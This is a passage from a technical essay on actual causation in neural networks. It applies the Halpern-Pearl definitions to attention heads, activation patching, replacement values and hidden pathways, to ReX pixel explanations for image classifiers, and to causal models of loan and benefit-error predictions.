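| k | Total without the larger head | Total without the smaller head | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 (not Mary) | 100 (not Mary) | Each head is a cause |
| 80 | 60 (not Mary) | 100 (Mary) | Only the larger head is a cause |
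| 50 | 60 (Mary) | 100 (Mary) | The two heads together are a cause, and each is part of it |

Holding the other head at its actual value makes no difference here, because neither head's output changes when we remove the other. When k is 80, the smaller head isn't part of any cause, since any set of heads whose removal prevents the prediction must include the larger head, and removing that head alone is enough.

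The heads contribute 100 and 60 units in all three cases, so knowing how much each head added to the logit isn't enough to determine which of them was a cause. We also need k, which in a language model depends on the next-highest logit, because the logit for "Mary" has to exceed it. The same two heads could therefore be separate causes on one prompt and joint causes on another where the runner-up's logit is lower.

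Unlike a company, which can't dump a negative amount, a head can subtract from a logit. If the smaller head's alternative values include −30, then at k = 80 the total can fall to 70, so the smaller head is also a cause.

Under the original and updated versions of the definition, each company is a cause when k is 50. When k is 80, whether the smaller company is a cause depends on how much the larger one could have dumped. The smaller company is a cause if the larger one could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if it could only have dumped 0 or 100. Halpern isn't sure about the right answer when k is 80. He notes that in law, people would typically want to call the smaller company a contributing cause, and he suggests handling the case with degrees of responsibility and blame.

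### Choosing the outcome event

For a language model, the natural outcome event is usually that the model produced a certain token. If the model samples its tokens, the random seed is part of the context and stays the same in every rerun.

The alternative is to define the outcome event by a threshold on a number, such as a logit or the difference between two logits. Strobel and colleagues define the event by a set of acceptable outputs and treat the choice of set as a modeling decision. In their loan example, the set contains every risk score of 0.5 or more. In their synthetic experiments, it contains every output within 0.3 of the actual one.

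An interval around the actual output is a stranger outcome event than a threshold, because raising the output can also prevent it. In the toy network, if the event is "Y is between 1 and 3", B = 0 becomes a cause, because setting B to 2 raises the lead to 4. This is correct, since the backup's inactivity did keep the lead from being higher, but it would baffle someone who wanted to know why the model predicted "Mary".

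The outcome event can also be something inside the network. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) describes a small model, Pythia 70M, that continues a numbered list with "4". An earlier analysis had traced this to a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it didn't explain what activated that feature. When Mueller made the feature's activity the target instead of the output, he found features for particular numbers in layer 0, sequences of numbers in layer 1 and increasing sequences in layer 2.

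A component that caused an intermediate event didn't necessarily cause the final output, so we have to test that separately. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder didn't cause the survival. The modified definition gives the same result, because without the boulder the hiker lives whether or not we hold the ducking fixed. Mueller expects that dependence in neural networks will quite often not be transitive.

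### Choosing the variables

Halpern and Pearl admitted in 2001 that much depends on choosing the "right" variables and that they had no general theory for choosing them. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue that the choice of variables is subjective, but that the world determines the equations once people have chosen the variables. A traffic engineer may blame a car accident on the road design while a psychologist blames it on the driver's recent breakup, and both can be right.

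For a transformer, the usual candidates for variables are attention heads, individual neurons and learned features. If only heads are variables, the MLP layers become part of the equations, so they respond to every intervention and we can't hold them fixed. We can then miss a cause, as we did when we folded B into the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) treats single neurons as the nodes of its causal graph. That gives us many more things to hold fixed, but also many more witness sets to try.

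*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) even divides the network's weights into components, to find which ones matter on a given input. It contrasts two standards for calling a set of components unimportant. The looser one requires that removing them all at once leave the output unchanged. The stricter one also requires that removing any subset of them leave it unchanged.

The two standards can give different results for a pair of components when removing either one changes the prediction but removing both does not, as when one adds what the other subtracts. Both components are important under the stricter standard but may count as unimportant under the looser one. The procedure above matches the stricter standard because it tests single components first, and each of these is a but-for cause.

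Halpern and Hitchcock also give a rule against logically related variables. If one variable records whether Martha said "hello" and another whether she said it loudly, we can't set the first to "no" and the second to "yes". The same problem arises if a causal model has one variable for the whole residual stream at some point and another for a learned feature that is a direction in that stream. The researcher can't hold the stream at its actual value while changing the feature, so they have to pick one of the two variables or split the stream into the feature and everything else.

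To decide how many variables to include, Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding more and checking whether the verdict stabilizes. They suspect that extra variables make no difference if they only add steps to existing paths, but may matter if they create new paths. In the toy network, P initially affects Y along a single path, and giving B its own variable adds a second. In a transformer, almost any later component we add creates another path, because each one reads from the same residual stream, so the verdict may not stabilize.

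Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proved that under the updated definition, adding variables to a model can switch the verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often, even if every new variable preserves all the relations among the old ones. Under suitable assumptions about which situations are normal, the verdict can change only once, from "cause" to "not a cause".

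### Choosing the alternative values

The Halpern-Pearl definition takes each variable's possible values as given. For the bottle, those are 0 and 1. A head's output at one position in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, so whoever runs the test has to choose which lists count as possible values. Strobel and colleagues avoid the problem by using only yes-or-no variables, and they say that extending their approach to continuous variables would first require specifying which interventions are allowed.

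Researchers mostly use one of these replacements:

- *Zero.* The component adds nothing.
- *The mean.* The component does what it does on average over some set of prompts.
- *A resampled value.* The component does what it did on another prompt, drawn at random.
- *A patched value.* The component does what it did on a chosen prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The managers" in place of "The manager".

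Setting a component's output to zero may not be neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, since later layers have learned to work with the component's usual output. Mueller considers zero generally unprincipled, except for units whose default value is zero, such as the learned features from a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, few of them active at once).

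Patching in a value from another input is the clearest way to test a single output. To find out why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John", we can replace a head's value with the one it has on the same sentence with Mary as the giver. This tests whether the prediction depended on what the head did differently between the two sentences, but doesn't test the effect of anything the head does in both.

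In real models, the choice of replacement value can matter a lot. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how well removing one head at a time identifies the backup heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scores 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with random noise of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. The paper's own method, which removes heads in combination, scores between 0.941 and 0.974 across the four replacements.

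In a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a set of heads that preserved much of the accuracy when every other head was zeroed. Yet removing that set did far less damage than removing the circuit the paper had identified. The paper suggests that other heads may do the same work, or that zeroing the rest may have removed heads that were interfering.

The choice of replacement value sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Replacing the output of a group of attention heads cut the model's accuracy on this task to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value specific to each problem.

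These are all averages over many prompts. They show that the choice can matter, but not how often it would reverse the verdict on a single prompt. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps the set of heads fixed, varies the replacement and reports how the effect changes, instead of assuming that one true circuit exists regardless of the method. This is a sensible practice that would carry over to single runs.

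The Halpern-Pearl definition covers every allowed value, so a researcher doesn't have to choose a single replacement. They could record a head's output on a large sample of ordinary text and allow all of those values. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a similar standard from a method called causal scrubbing, in which an irrelevant component must be replaceable with any value it took during pretraining. Replacing the component with its mean is a strictly weaker test, and in early experiments the full standard was much harder to meet.

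### States the network never enters

Forcing a component to a new value can put the network into a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. One natural state lies r to the right of the center, and another lies r above it. Taking the first neuron's value from the first state and the second neuron's value from the second gives a state r√2 from the center, which is outside the disc even though each value occurs naturally on its own.

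Grant and colleagues call such a shift harmless if it makes no difference to the later computation that a claim is about. They call it pernicious if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs and affects the output only because of the intervention. They give a small example with four inputs and three hidden units, in which the network chooses class A if the units' total output is positive:

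- The natural inputs for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
- The natural inputs for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).
- The third unit is active only if the first two numbers add up to more than the last two, which is not true of any of these inputs.

Researchers commonly turn a B into an A by adding the average difference between the classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network switches to class A, but the third unit supplies the entire score of 0.5 and the other two supply nothing. A researcher who looked only at the answer would think the intervention had worked through the network's usual route.

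One safeguard is to measure how far the new value is from the natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, flags a patched value that is more than two standard deviations from normal, allowing for correlations. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in scores. But a real cause would also have a large effect, so this rule can't distinguish a hidden pathway from an ordinary cause that we replaced with an unusual value.

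Liu and Chen (2026) tested distance measures directly in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four language models ranging from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them.

On a pronoun task, some interventions produced the expected answer through a planted pathway and others produced it genuinely. Two common distance measures were worse than chance at identifying the planted-pathway interventions, which tended to be closer to natural values than the genuine ones. The measure that *reward-lens* uses scored between 0.28 and 0.82 across models and tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

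Checking later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the answer's margin disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

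Liu and Chen also found that training an intervention to succeed makes the problem much worse. Distributed alignment search learns which direction in a network's activity to swap between two runs. When they trained it on models whose planted pathways drove neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. The same risk arises when applying the Halpern-Pearl definition, because a single working alternative value is enough to make something a cause. An optimizer that searches for such a value without limits may well find a hidden pathway, so the researcher should fix the allowed values before the search begins.

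Ordinary patches look safer, since at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in the four models without planted pathways relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exception was a restricted form of the trained search in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task relied heavily on them. In models with planted pathways, the same check detected at least 80% of cases involving out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those involving only unnatural combinations. Unnatural combinations could therefore be common in ordinary patching without this check detecting them.

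Tests for actual causation often combine activations that no prompt can produce together. The run that made P a cause in the toy network had P = 0 and B = 0, which no prompt can produce because B switches on whenever P is low. Every witness set that changes the test's result creates a mismatch like this, as the one for Suzy's throw did. The mismatch is harmless in the toy network because Y only adds up its inputs. In a real network, later layers might react to the mismatch itself, and the prediction could then change for a reason unrelated to the original run.

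Banning unnatural combinations altogether would be worse. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online essay, describes a model with two inputs, only one of which affects the output. If we consider only cases in which the two inputs are equal, a simplified causal model that names the wrong input can pass every check. We have to make the inputs differ to tell which one matters. Likewise, if we only let P and B vary together as they naturally do, we can't hold B at 0 while P falls, so P appears to have no effect, just as it did when B had no variable of its own.

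## Naming the input features behind one prediction

A list of neurons would not help a bank's customer understand why a network classified them as high risk. Many researchers therefore use only the input features and the output as variables, and treat the whole network as one equation for the output. They can then change the inputs without overwriting anything inside the network, although the changed inputs may be ones that the network would never normally receive.

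The customer can learn from an actual cause what would have had to be different for the classification to change. They may also want to know which facts about them were enough to produce it, whatever else was true of them. Halpern's definition of an *explanation* requires both.

### From causes to explanations

The definition builds on the idea of a *sufficient cause*. In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in (M, u) if four conditions hold:

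- SC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- SC2: At least one of the events in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ in (M, u).
- SC3: (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every context u′.
- SC4: No smaller set of variables taken from X satisfies SC1, SC2 and SC3.

The new condition, SC3, requires a sufficient cause to guarantee the outcome in every context, whereas an actual cause only has to make a difference in the context we are asking about.

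The three arsonists from earlier show how far apart these can be. Suppose there are four possible contexts:

| Context | Matches the forest needs | Who drops a match | Actual causes of the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| u<sub>1</sub> | One | First and second | The two matches jointly |
| u<sub>2</sub> | One | All three | The three matches jointly |
| u<sub>3</sub> | Two | First and third | Each of the two matches |
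| u<sub>4</sub> | Two | Nobody | No fire |

The first and second arsonists' matches together guarantee a fire in all four contexts, because two matches are always enough. Neither match does so alone, because one isn't enough in u<sub>4</sub>. The pair is therefore a sufficient cause in u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub>, but not in u<sub>3</sub>, where the second arsonist didn't drop a match. In u<sub>2</sub>, the actual cause is all three matches, but any two of them are a sufficient cause.

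Chockler and Halpern list only the first three contexts, but the example needs something like the fourth. In each of those three, the first arsonist's match guarantees a fire without the second's, so the pair would fail SC4.

SC2 excludes events that guarantee an outcome without making any difference to it. Suppose that A copies B, and C is 1 if either A or B is 1. If B = 1, then A and C are 1 as well. Setting A to 1 guarantees C, but setting A to 0 leaves C at 1 because B is still 1. Setting B to 0 makes both A and C 0. So B is a cause of C, and A isn't part of any cause of C.

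An explanation is relative to a set K of contexts, which lets the person asking restrict the possibilities they consider. X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if:

- EX1: In every context in K where X = x and φ both hold, some event in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ. Also, setting X to x makes φ true in every context in K.
- EX2: No smaller set of variables taken from X satisfies EX1.
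- EX3: X = x and φ both hold in at least one context in K.

If someone knows that the context is u<sub>1</sub> or u<sub>2</sub>, where one match is enough, the first arsonist's match explains the fire by itself. Someone who considers all four contexts possible needs an explanation that includes two matches.

These conditions are often too strict in practice, so a *partial explanation* with goodness (α, β) relaxes EX1. It only requires the first half of EX1 to hold with probability at least α, among the contexts where X = x and φ both hold, and the second half to hold with probability at least β.

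### When inputs don't affect one another

Chockler and Halpern apply this to an image classifier by treating each pixel as a variable and each possible image as a context. They start from *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), which used Halpern's definition to compare methods that score every feature, such as LIME and SHAP, with methods that look for a similar input that gets a different output.

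But Mothilal and colleagues had changed Halpern's definition to require that some subset of the explanation be an actual cause by itself in each context. Halpern lets the cause include events from outside the explanation.

The change matters in an election with three voters where one vote is enough to win. A's vote guarantees the win, so it is an explanation by Halpern's definition. But when all three vote for the candidate, the only actual cause is the three votes jointly, so only all three together are an explanation in Mothilal and colleagues' version. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws. Either pair is then an explanation by Halpern's definition, but only the combination is one in the altered version.

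Chockler and Halpern also prove that we can skip SC2 when checking a set of pixels if four assumptions hold: no pixel affects another, every combination of pixel values is a possible image, the label depends directly only on the pixels, and some change to the pixels would change the label.

A minimal change to the pixels that alters the label must involve at least one pixel from the sufficient set, because those pixels guarantee the label as long as they all keep their values. Since the change is minimal, the pixels in it are an actual cause. So at least one pixel in the sufficient set is part of a cause, as SC2 requires.

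The same independence makes witness sets unnecessary. If changing one pixel never affects another, the other pixels keep their actual values whether or not we hold them there. AC2 therefore reduces to the but-for test, and a cause is a minimal set of input features for which some new values would change the output. Researchers who study explanations with formal logic call such a set a *contrastive explanation*. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows that it is equivalent to an actual cause in this setting. The words of the Mary prompt are also independent, since replacing one leaves the others unchanged.

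In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) defend the independence assumption for images. A cat's ear usually has an eye near it, but they argue that this is only a correlation. Covering the ear with a colored patch doesn't change the pixels of the eye, and the result is still a valid image. Their argument seems right for a classifier that receives only pixel values.

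### Searching for pixels with ReX

Chockler and colleagues built ReX, a tool that looks for a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the classifier to give the original label when all other pixels are masked, usually with zeros. ReX only needs to run the classifier on altered images, so it also works on models whose internals are secret.

ReX starts by splitting the image at random into four rectangles and running the classifier on every combination of them. Each rectangle's score depends on how many others ReX has to mask for the label to change when it masks that rectangle too. ReX then splits the important rectangles into four again, repeating this until the pieces are smaller than 10 pixels or all four score the same. If the classifier gives the label only when two rectangles are both visible, ReX keeps one visible while it splits the other.

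A single unlucky split can give a crude result, so by default ReX repeats this from 20 random starting points and averages the scores. Finally, it takes a fully masked image and restores pixels in order of score until the original label returns. The restored pixels are always enough to produce that label when the rest of the image is masked, but the set is only approximately minimal because an exact search would be intractable.

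With ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, these sets averaged 3.3% of the image on ImageNet photographs. The same final step needed 6.5% of the image when applied to LIME's scores and 66.9% when applied to those from one version of SHAP. The size also depends on the classifier, as ReX needed 16.9% of the image for a vision transformer.

Chockler and colleagues prove that each of these sets, if exactly minimal, corresponds to an actual cause in the context where the whole image is masked, assuming that the classifier gives the blank image some other label. In that context, the masking of those pixels is a cause of the classifier *not* giving the original label. In the election, this is like learning that A's vote would have been enough if nobody else had voted. It is easy to misread such a set as the cause of the label itself.

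To find an actual cause of the original image's label, we have to start from the full image and look for a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the label. Kelly and Chockler call such a set a *necessary explanation*. If the masked value is the only alternative we allow for each pixel, the set is exactly an actual cause under the modified definition.

They also define a *complete explanation*, which is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary. In one example, ResNet50 labels a photograph "washbasin" with confidence 0.6. Given only the sufficient pixels, it still outputs that label, but with confidence 0.04. When they masked the complete explanation, the label changed to "toilet seat".

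Reproducing the original confidence as well as the label took 82% of that photograph. Across the datasets and classifiers tested, ReX needed about 4% of an image to reproduce the label and about 53% for a complete explanation, which also reproduces the original confidence.

Kelly and Chockler also found that a sufficient set can stop being sufficient when more of the image is visible. In one case, a small set of pixels was enough for "ladybug", but restoring at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The model labels the full photograph "ladybug". So a set that passes ReX's test, which masks everything else, may fail EX1 if K contains every partly masked version of the image, because the set must then guarantee the label in all of them.

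The masked images are also unlike anything in the training data. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, who used ReX to compare classifiers in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), accept that this is true of virtually every image ReX creates. ReX's results therefore show how the classifier responds to a few patches on a blank background. They're useful for finding out what the classifier can recognize, but are weaker evidence about which pixels it relied on in the full photograph.

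### Why one image has several explanations

The definition of a sufficient set allows one input to have several. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, extended ReX to look for several sets in the same image. They found three in a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket". Two include part of the racket. The third is part of the player's shorts, and it gives the label slightly higher confidence than either of the others. A tool that returned only one set could easily have missed the shorts.

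About 92% of the 3,923 ImageNet images tested with ResNet50 had more than one non-overlapping sufficient set. When each set had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, the figure fell to about 48%. If the sets may overlap, a single image can have an enormous number of them. Suppose a classifier checks whether at least half the pixels are green, and the whole image is green. Then every set containing exactly half the pixels is an explanation.

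An actual cause tends to be larger when there are more sufficient sets. Kelly and Chockler prove that every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set if the classifier is *monotonic*, meaning that revealing more of an image never loses the original label. ReX found four separate sufficient sets in a photograph of a starfish. For a monotonic classifier, any set of pixels whose masking removed the label "starfish" would have to include at least one pixel from each of the four. The ladybug shows that real classifiers aren't monotonic, so this result is only a rough guide to their behavior.

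### Explaining "no tumor"

For a negative label, causes tend to be small and sufficient sets large. A classifier might divide a brain scan into ten regions and output "no tumor" only if all ten look clear. Changing any one region could flip the label, so each region's appearance is a cause by itself. But the only sufficient set is all ten regions.

Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's definition already covers such cases, but they identify a problem when the positive label is rare. A pixel may belong to an explanation of "tumor" in someone else's scan and have a different value in this one. Most scans with this pixel value get "no tumor" because most scans do. Changing the pixel along with the others in the tumor explanation would typically produce "tumor". The single pixel is therefore a partial explanation of "no tumor" with high α and β, but the patient learns nothing from it.

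Their remedy is to take the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumor, and to require α and β very close to 1. An explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumor sites, with values that rule out a tumor there. A radiologist explains a negative result to a colleague in a similar way. If we know how small a tumor can be, healthy pixels spaced too closely for a tumor to fit between them would also be enough.

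Most tools can't produce such an explanation, because they build explanations by ranking pixels, and no ranking is obvious when a tumor could be anywhere. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a small change that flips the label. They take a scan labeled negative, find the most similar positive scan, and use ReX to find the pixels that explain the positive label. They then change the pixel values in a small rectangle of the negative scan, step by step, toward the values of those pixels. If the label doesn't flip, they try a larger rectangle.

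The better version of the method flipped the labels of 85% of 560 brain scans that a classifier had labeled negative, within set limits on how different the new image could look. It flipped the labels of 67% of 277 skin lesion images. Methods that replace or regenerate much of the image flipped more of the skin labels when the limits were looser.

This method comes closer to finding actual causes than masking does. Because pixels are independent, any set of changed pixels that flips the label contains an actual cause of the original label, although a smaller set inside the rectangle might also have been enough. The new image doesn't have to look like a real tumor, because Kelly and colleagues want to find small, medically meaningless changes that flip the label and so reveal a fault in the classifier.

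### When inputs do affect one another

Chockler and Halpern give an example in which treating pixels as independent would be a mistake. Two pixels have separate power switches, but the second pixel turns off whenever the first is on, and the classifier outputs "active" if either pixel is on. This has the same structure as the Suzy and Billy model, with pixels in place of rocks, so if both switches are on, we need a witness set to identify the first as a cause. In 2024, they knew of no explanation method that handled such connections.

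They are rare in images but common in tables of facts about people. In the loan example of Strobel and colleagues, each applicant has five yes-or-no features: high income (I), a guarantor (G), high expenses (E), negative cashflow (N) and unsecured exposure (L). Income and the guarantor come straight from the context. The other three have equations:

- E = I ⊕ U<sub>E</sub>
- N = (E ∧ ¬I) ⊕ U<sub>N</sub>
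- L = (N ∧ ¬G) ⊕ U<sub>L</sub>

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or". Each U stands for background factors and, when it is 1, reverses the value the rest of the equation would give. A network then computes a risk score from the five features, and a score of 0.5 or more means high risk.

The first applicant has a high income and no guarantor, with U<sub>E</sub> = 0 and U<sub>N</sub> = U<sub>L</sub> = 1. The network gives a score of 0.66.

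| Run | E | N | L | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | High risk |
| Set E to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Low risk |
| Set N to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High risk |
| Set N to 0, hold L at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Low risk |

High expenses are a but-for cause, because without them the score falls to 0.41. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but only with L in the witness set. If we remove the negative cashflow and let L change as a result, unsecured exposure appears and keeps the applicant at high risk.

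Because of the ⊕, the equation implies that ending the applicant's negative cashflow would create unsecured exposure, which is hard to believe. Negative cashflow without a guarantor normally leads to unsecured exposure, but this applicant is an exception. The equation represents an exception by reversing the rule's result, so the result is also reversed when the cashflow is fine. If the background factor simply prevented the exposure, negative cashflow would be a plain but-for cause. The verdict would be the same, but the applicant would get a more sensible explanation of it.

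For a second applicant, the causes depend on whether we model the dependencies between features. This person has a guarantor, high expenses and unsecured exposure, but neither a high income nor negative cashflow, and the network again predicts high risk. The lack of a high income is a cause by itself, because setting I to 1 also changes other features, including E, which falls to 0. High expenses and unsecured exposure together are a second cause, with cashflow held fixed. If we treat the five features as independent, no single feature is a cause, and the causes are three pairs: income with expenses, income with exposure, and expenses with exposure.

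### Searching without trying every combination

In any one test, each variable belongs to the candidate cause, stays fixed at its actual value, or follows its equation. With three options for each of 28 variables, there are about 3<sup>28</sup>, or 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, pairs of a candidate cause and a witness set.

Strobel and colleagues avoid checking these one by one. For each candidate, they start without deciding which of the other variables are held and which are free. They represent each undecided variable by an interval that covers both possibilities, then calculate an interval that must contain the network's output. For this calculation, they replace the logical operations with arithmetic that gives the same results on 0 and 1. For example, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab.

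If the whole output interval is at 0.5 or above, no witness set in that group can work, so they discard the group. If the whole interval is below 0.5, the candidate passes AC2. Otherwise, they split the group by whether one undecided variable is held or free, and calculate a new interval for each part. This strategy is called *branch and bound*.

For the first applicant's income, the initial interval runs from 0.08 to 1.00, which is too wide to determine whether the high income is a cause. Splitting on cashflow and then on expenses gives four intervals, all at or above 0.5, so the high income is not a cause.

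The search returns every minimal cause, each with a smallest possible witness set, and its results matched brute force wherever both finished. On small networks with randomly generated causal models, it completed all nine runs at every size up to 28 variables within the limit of 180 seconds per run. The median time at 28 variables was 34.5 seconds. At 30 variables, a third of the runs timed out. Brute force finished no runs with 22 or more variables.

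In 68.7% of the 115 completed runs, the prediction had more than one minimal cause, and in 29.6% it had at least 15. Of the 10,885 causes, only 52 consisted of a single variable. A complete list of causes like these is useful for auditing a network, but I doubt a rejected loan applicant would get much from it.

### What goes wrong when we ignore dependencies

Strobel and colleagues also tested their method on the main food-assistance program in the United States. They trained a network to predict which households' benefit decisions contained errors, and built a causal model from the federal eligibility rules. The model has 20 yes-or-no variables, ten of which are determined by the other ten. The households that the network flagged in the test data fell into only 11 distinct profiles.

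The median profile had 23 causes when the researchers included the dependencies among the variables, and 50 when they treated all 20 variables as independent. They counted 14.9% of the 1,118 causes they found under independence as spurious. On their synthetic models, 5.0% of the causes found under independence were spurious, and another 74.3% were valid interventions but not minimal. In those models, they recovered only a third of the true minimal causes when they assumed independence.

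"Spurious" here means only that the change no longer flips the prediction once the variables that depend on it have responded. But the modified definition lets us hold all those variables at their actual values, which gives the network exactly the same input as in the independent version. So a "spurious" cause still satisfies AC2, and must either be an actual cause or contain one. The error in treating features as independent is that it produces sets with unnecessary members and misses smaller causes, like the second applicant's income.

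Holding those variables fixed is debatable when they follow from the others by definition. The food-assistance model has one variable for "has an elderly or disabled member" and another for its negation. Holding one fixed while changing the other describes an impossible household and breaks Halpern and Hitchcock's rule against logically related variables. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with actions, since a cause may include "eligible", which a caseworker can't change without changing the facts that determine it.

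The method has other limits. Every variable is yes-or-no, so someone first has to turn an income into "high" or "not high". And 28 features is far fewer than the roughly 50,000 pixels in the images that ReX handles.

Someone also has to supply the causal model of the inputs. The network's own equations take the features as given, so they don't specify how a person's income affects their expenses. The food-assistance model comes from written rules and still leaves out deductions and state waivers. A bank would have to estimate the connections between income, expenses and cashflow, and the answer depends on them. Without those connections, the second applicant's lack of a high income is no longer a cause on its own.

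## What activation patching and averages say about one output

Most experiments on the internals of language models use *activation patching*, which copies a component's value from one run into another and measures the change in the output. The researcher needs two prompts. For the Mary sentence, the counterfactual prompt might be the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name appears twice. After recording a run on each prompt, the researcher can patch in either direction:

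- *Noising* starts from the original prompt and overwrites the component with its value from the counterfactual run.
- *Denoising* starts from the counterfactual prompt and overwrites the component with its value from the original run.

In both cases everything after the component recomputes, and the result is usually a number, such as the lead of "Mary" over "John".

### Patching in terms of the definition

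Noising one component is a but-for test. The context is the original prompt, the alternative value comes from the counterfactual prompt, and the witness set is empty. The test is graded, because it measures how far the lead of "Mary" over "John" falls rather than whether the outcome event still occurs. To decide whether the component is a but-for cause, we have to check the prediction in the patched run. A patch that lowers the lead from 6 to 1 has a large effect but leaves "Mary" ahead, while one that lowers it from 0.3 to −0.1 puts "John" ahead.

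Denoising tests whether the component's original value is enough to bring "Mary" back in a different context, where everything before and beside the component comes from another prompt. This resembles condition SC3 for a sufficient cause, except that SC3 requires the value to be enough in every context, not just the one tested.

We can also read denoising as a but-for test on the counterfactual prompt. If restoring a head's original value makes the model predict "Mary" there, then the head's counterfactual value was a but-for cause of the model *not* predicting "Mary". Similarly, the masking of ReX's sufficient pixels was a but-for cause of the model not giving the original label on the fully masked image.

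Neither procedure searches over witness sets, so both can miss preemption. In the toy network with primary head P and backup B, suppose the counterfactual prompt sets P to 0. Noising P lowers the lead only from 2 to 1, because B switches on, and the model still predicts "Mary". Denoising P doesn't change the prediction either, because B is already on in the counterfactual run and the model predicts "Mary" there too. P is still a cause, as we saw by holding B at 0.

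### Where noising and denoising disagree

Noising and denoising the same component can give very different numbers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out what separates them. Let x be the original prompt and x′ the counterfactual one, and let m and m′ be the component's values in those two runs. Y(x) is the lead on the original prompt, Y(x, m′) is the lead on the original prompt with the component patched to m′, and so on. Then:

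- Noising effect = Y(x) − Y(x, m′)
- Denoising effect = Y(x′, m) − Y(x′)

Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the *interaction*:

Interaction = Y(x) − Y(x, m′) − Y(x′, m) + Y(x′)

The noising effect is the denoising effect plus the interaction, and four runs are enough to calculate all three. The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the network processes the original prompt or the counterfactual one.

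The Halpern-Pearl definition keeps the context fixed at the original prompt, so noising is more relevant than denoising to a question about the original output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the *pure indirect effect*, following the statistical literature on mediation, but "pure" here does not mean that it is a truer measure of what the component did.

To see how the interaction arises, suppose two heads in the same layer, Q and R, both output 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, and the model predicts "Mary" if Y is above 0. The table gives the results of patching Q under three rules for computing Y.

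| Rule for Y | Original run | Original run, Q set to 0 | Counterfactual run, Q set to 2 | Counterfactual run | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q + R − 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Q + R capped at 3, minus 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Q × R − 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With the plain sum, Q contributes the same amount whether or not R is active. With the cap, Q contributes less when R is active, so the interaction is negative. With the product, Q contributes only when R is active, so noising attributes the whole change to Q, while denoising attributes none of it to Q.

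However, the interaction doesn't determine which heads are causes. Under the product rule, each head is a but-for cause of "Mary". Under the plain sum and the capped sum, the model still predicts "Mary" when we remove either head alone but not when we remove both, so the two heads are jointly a cause. The plain sum therefore has a joint cause but no interaction. Interaction depends on how the lead changes, while causation also depends on where the lead crosses zero.

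### Why interactions are normal in a transformer

A head adds its output to the residual stream, but most of what is in the stream goes around that head, including the outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in its layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the part that goes around the head its *bypass*. Later layers receive the sum of the two and apply nonlinear operations to it, such as normalizing it and computing attention weights, so the effect of a head's output on those layers generally depends on what else is in the stream.

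They also prove an upper limit on the size of the interaction:

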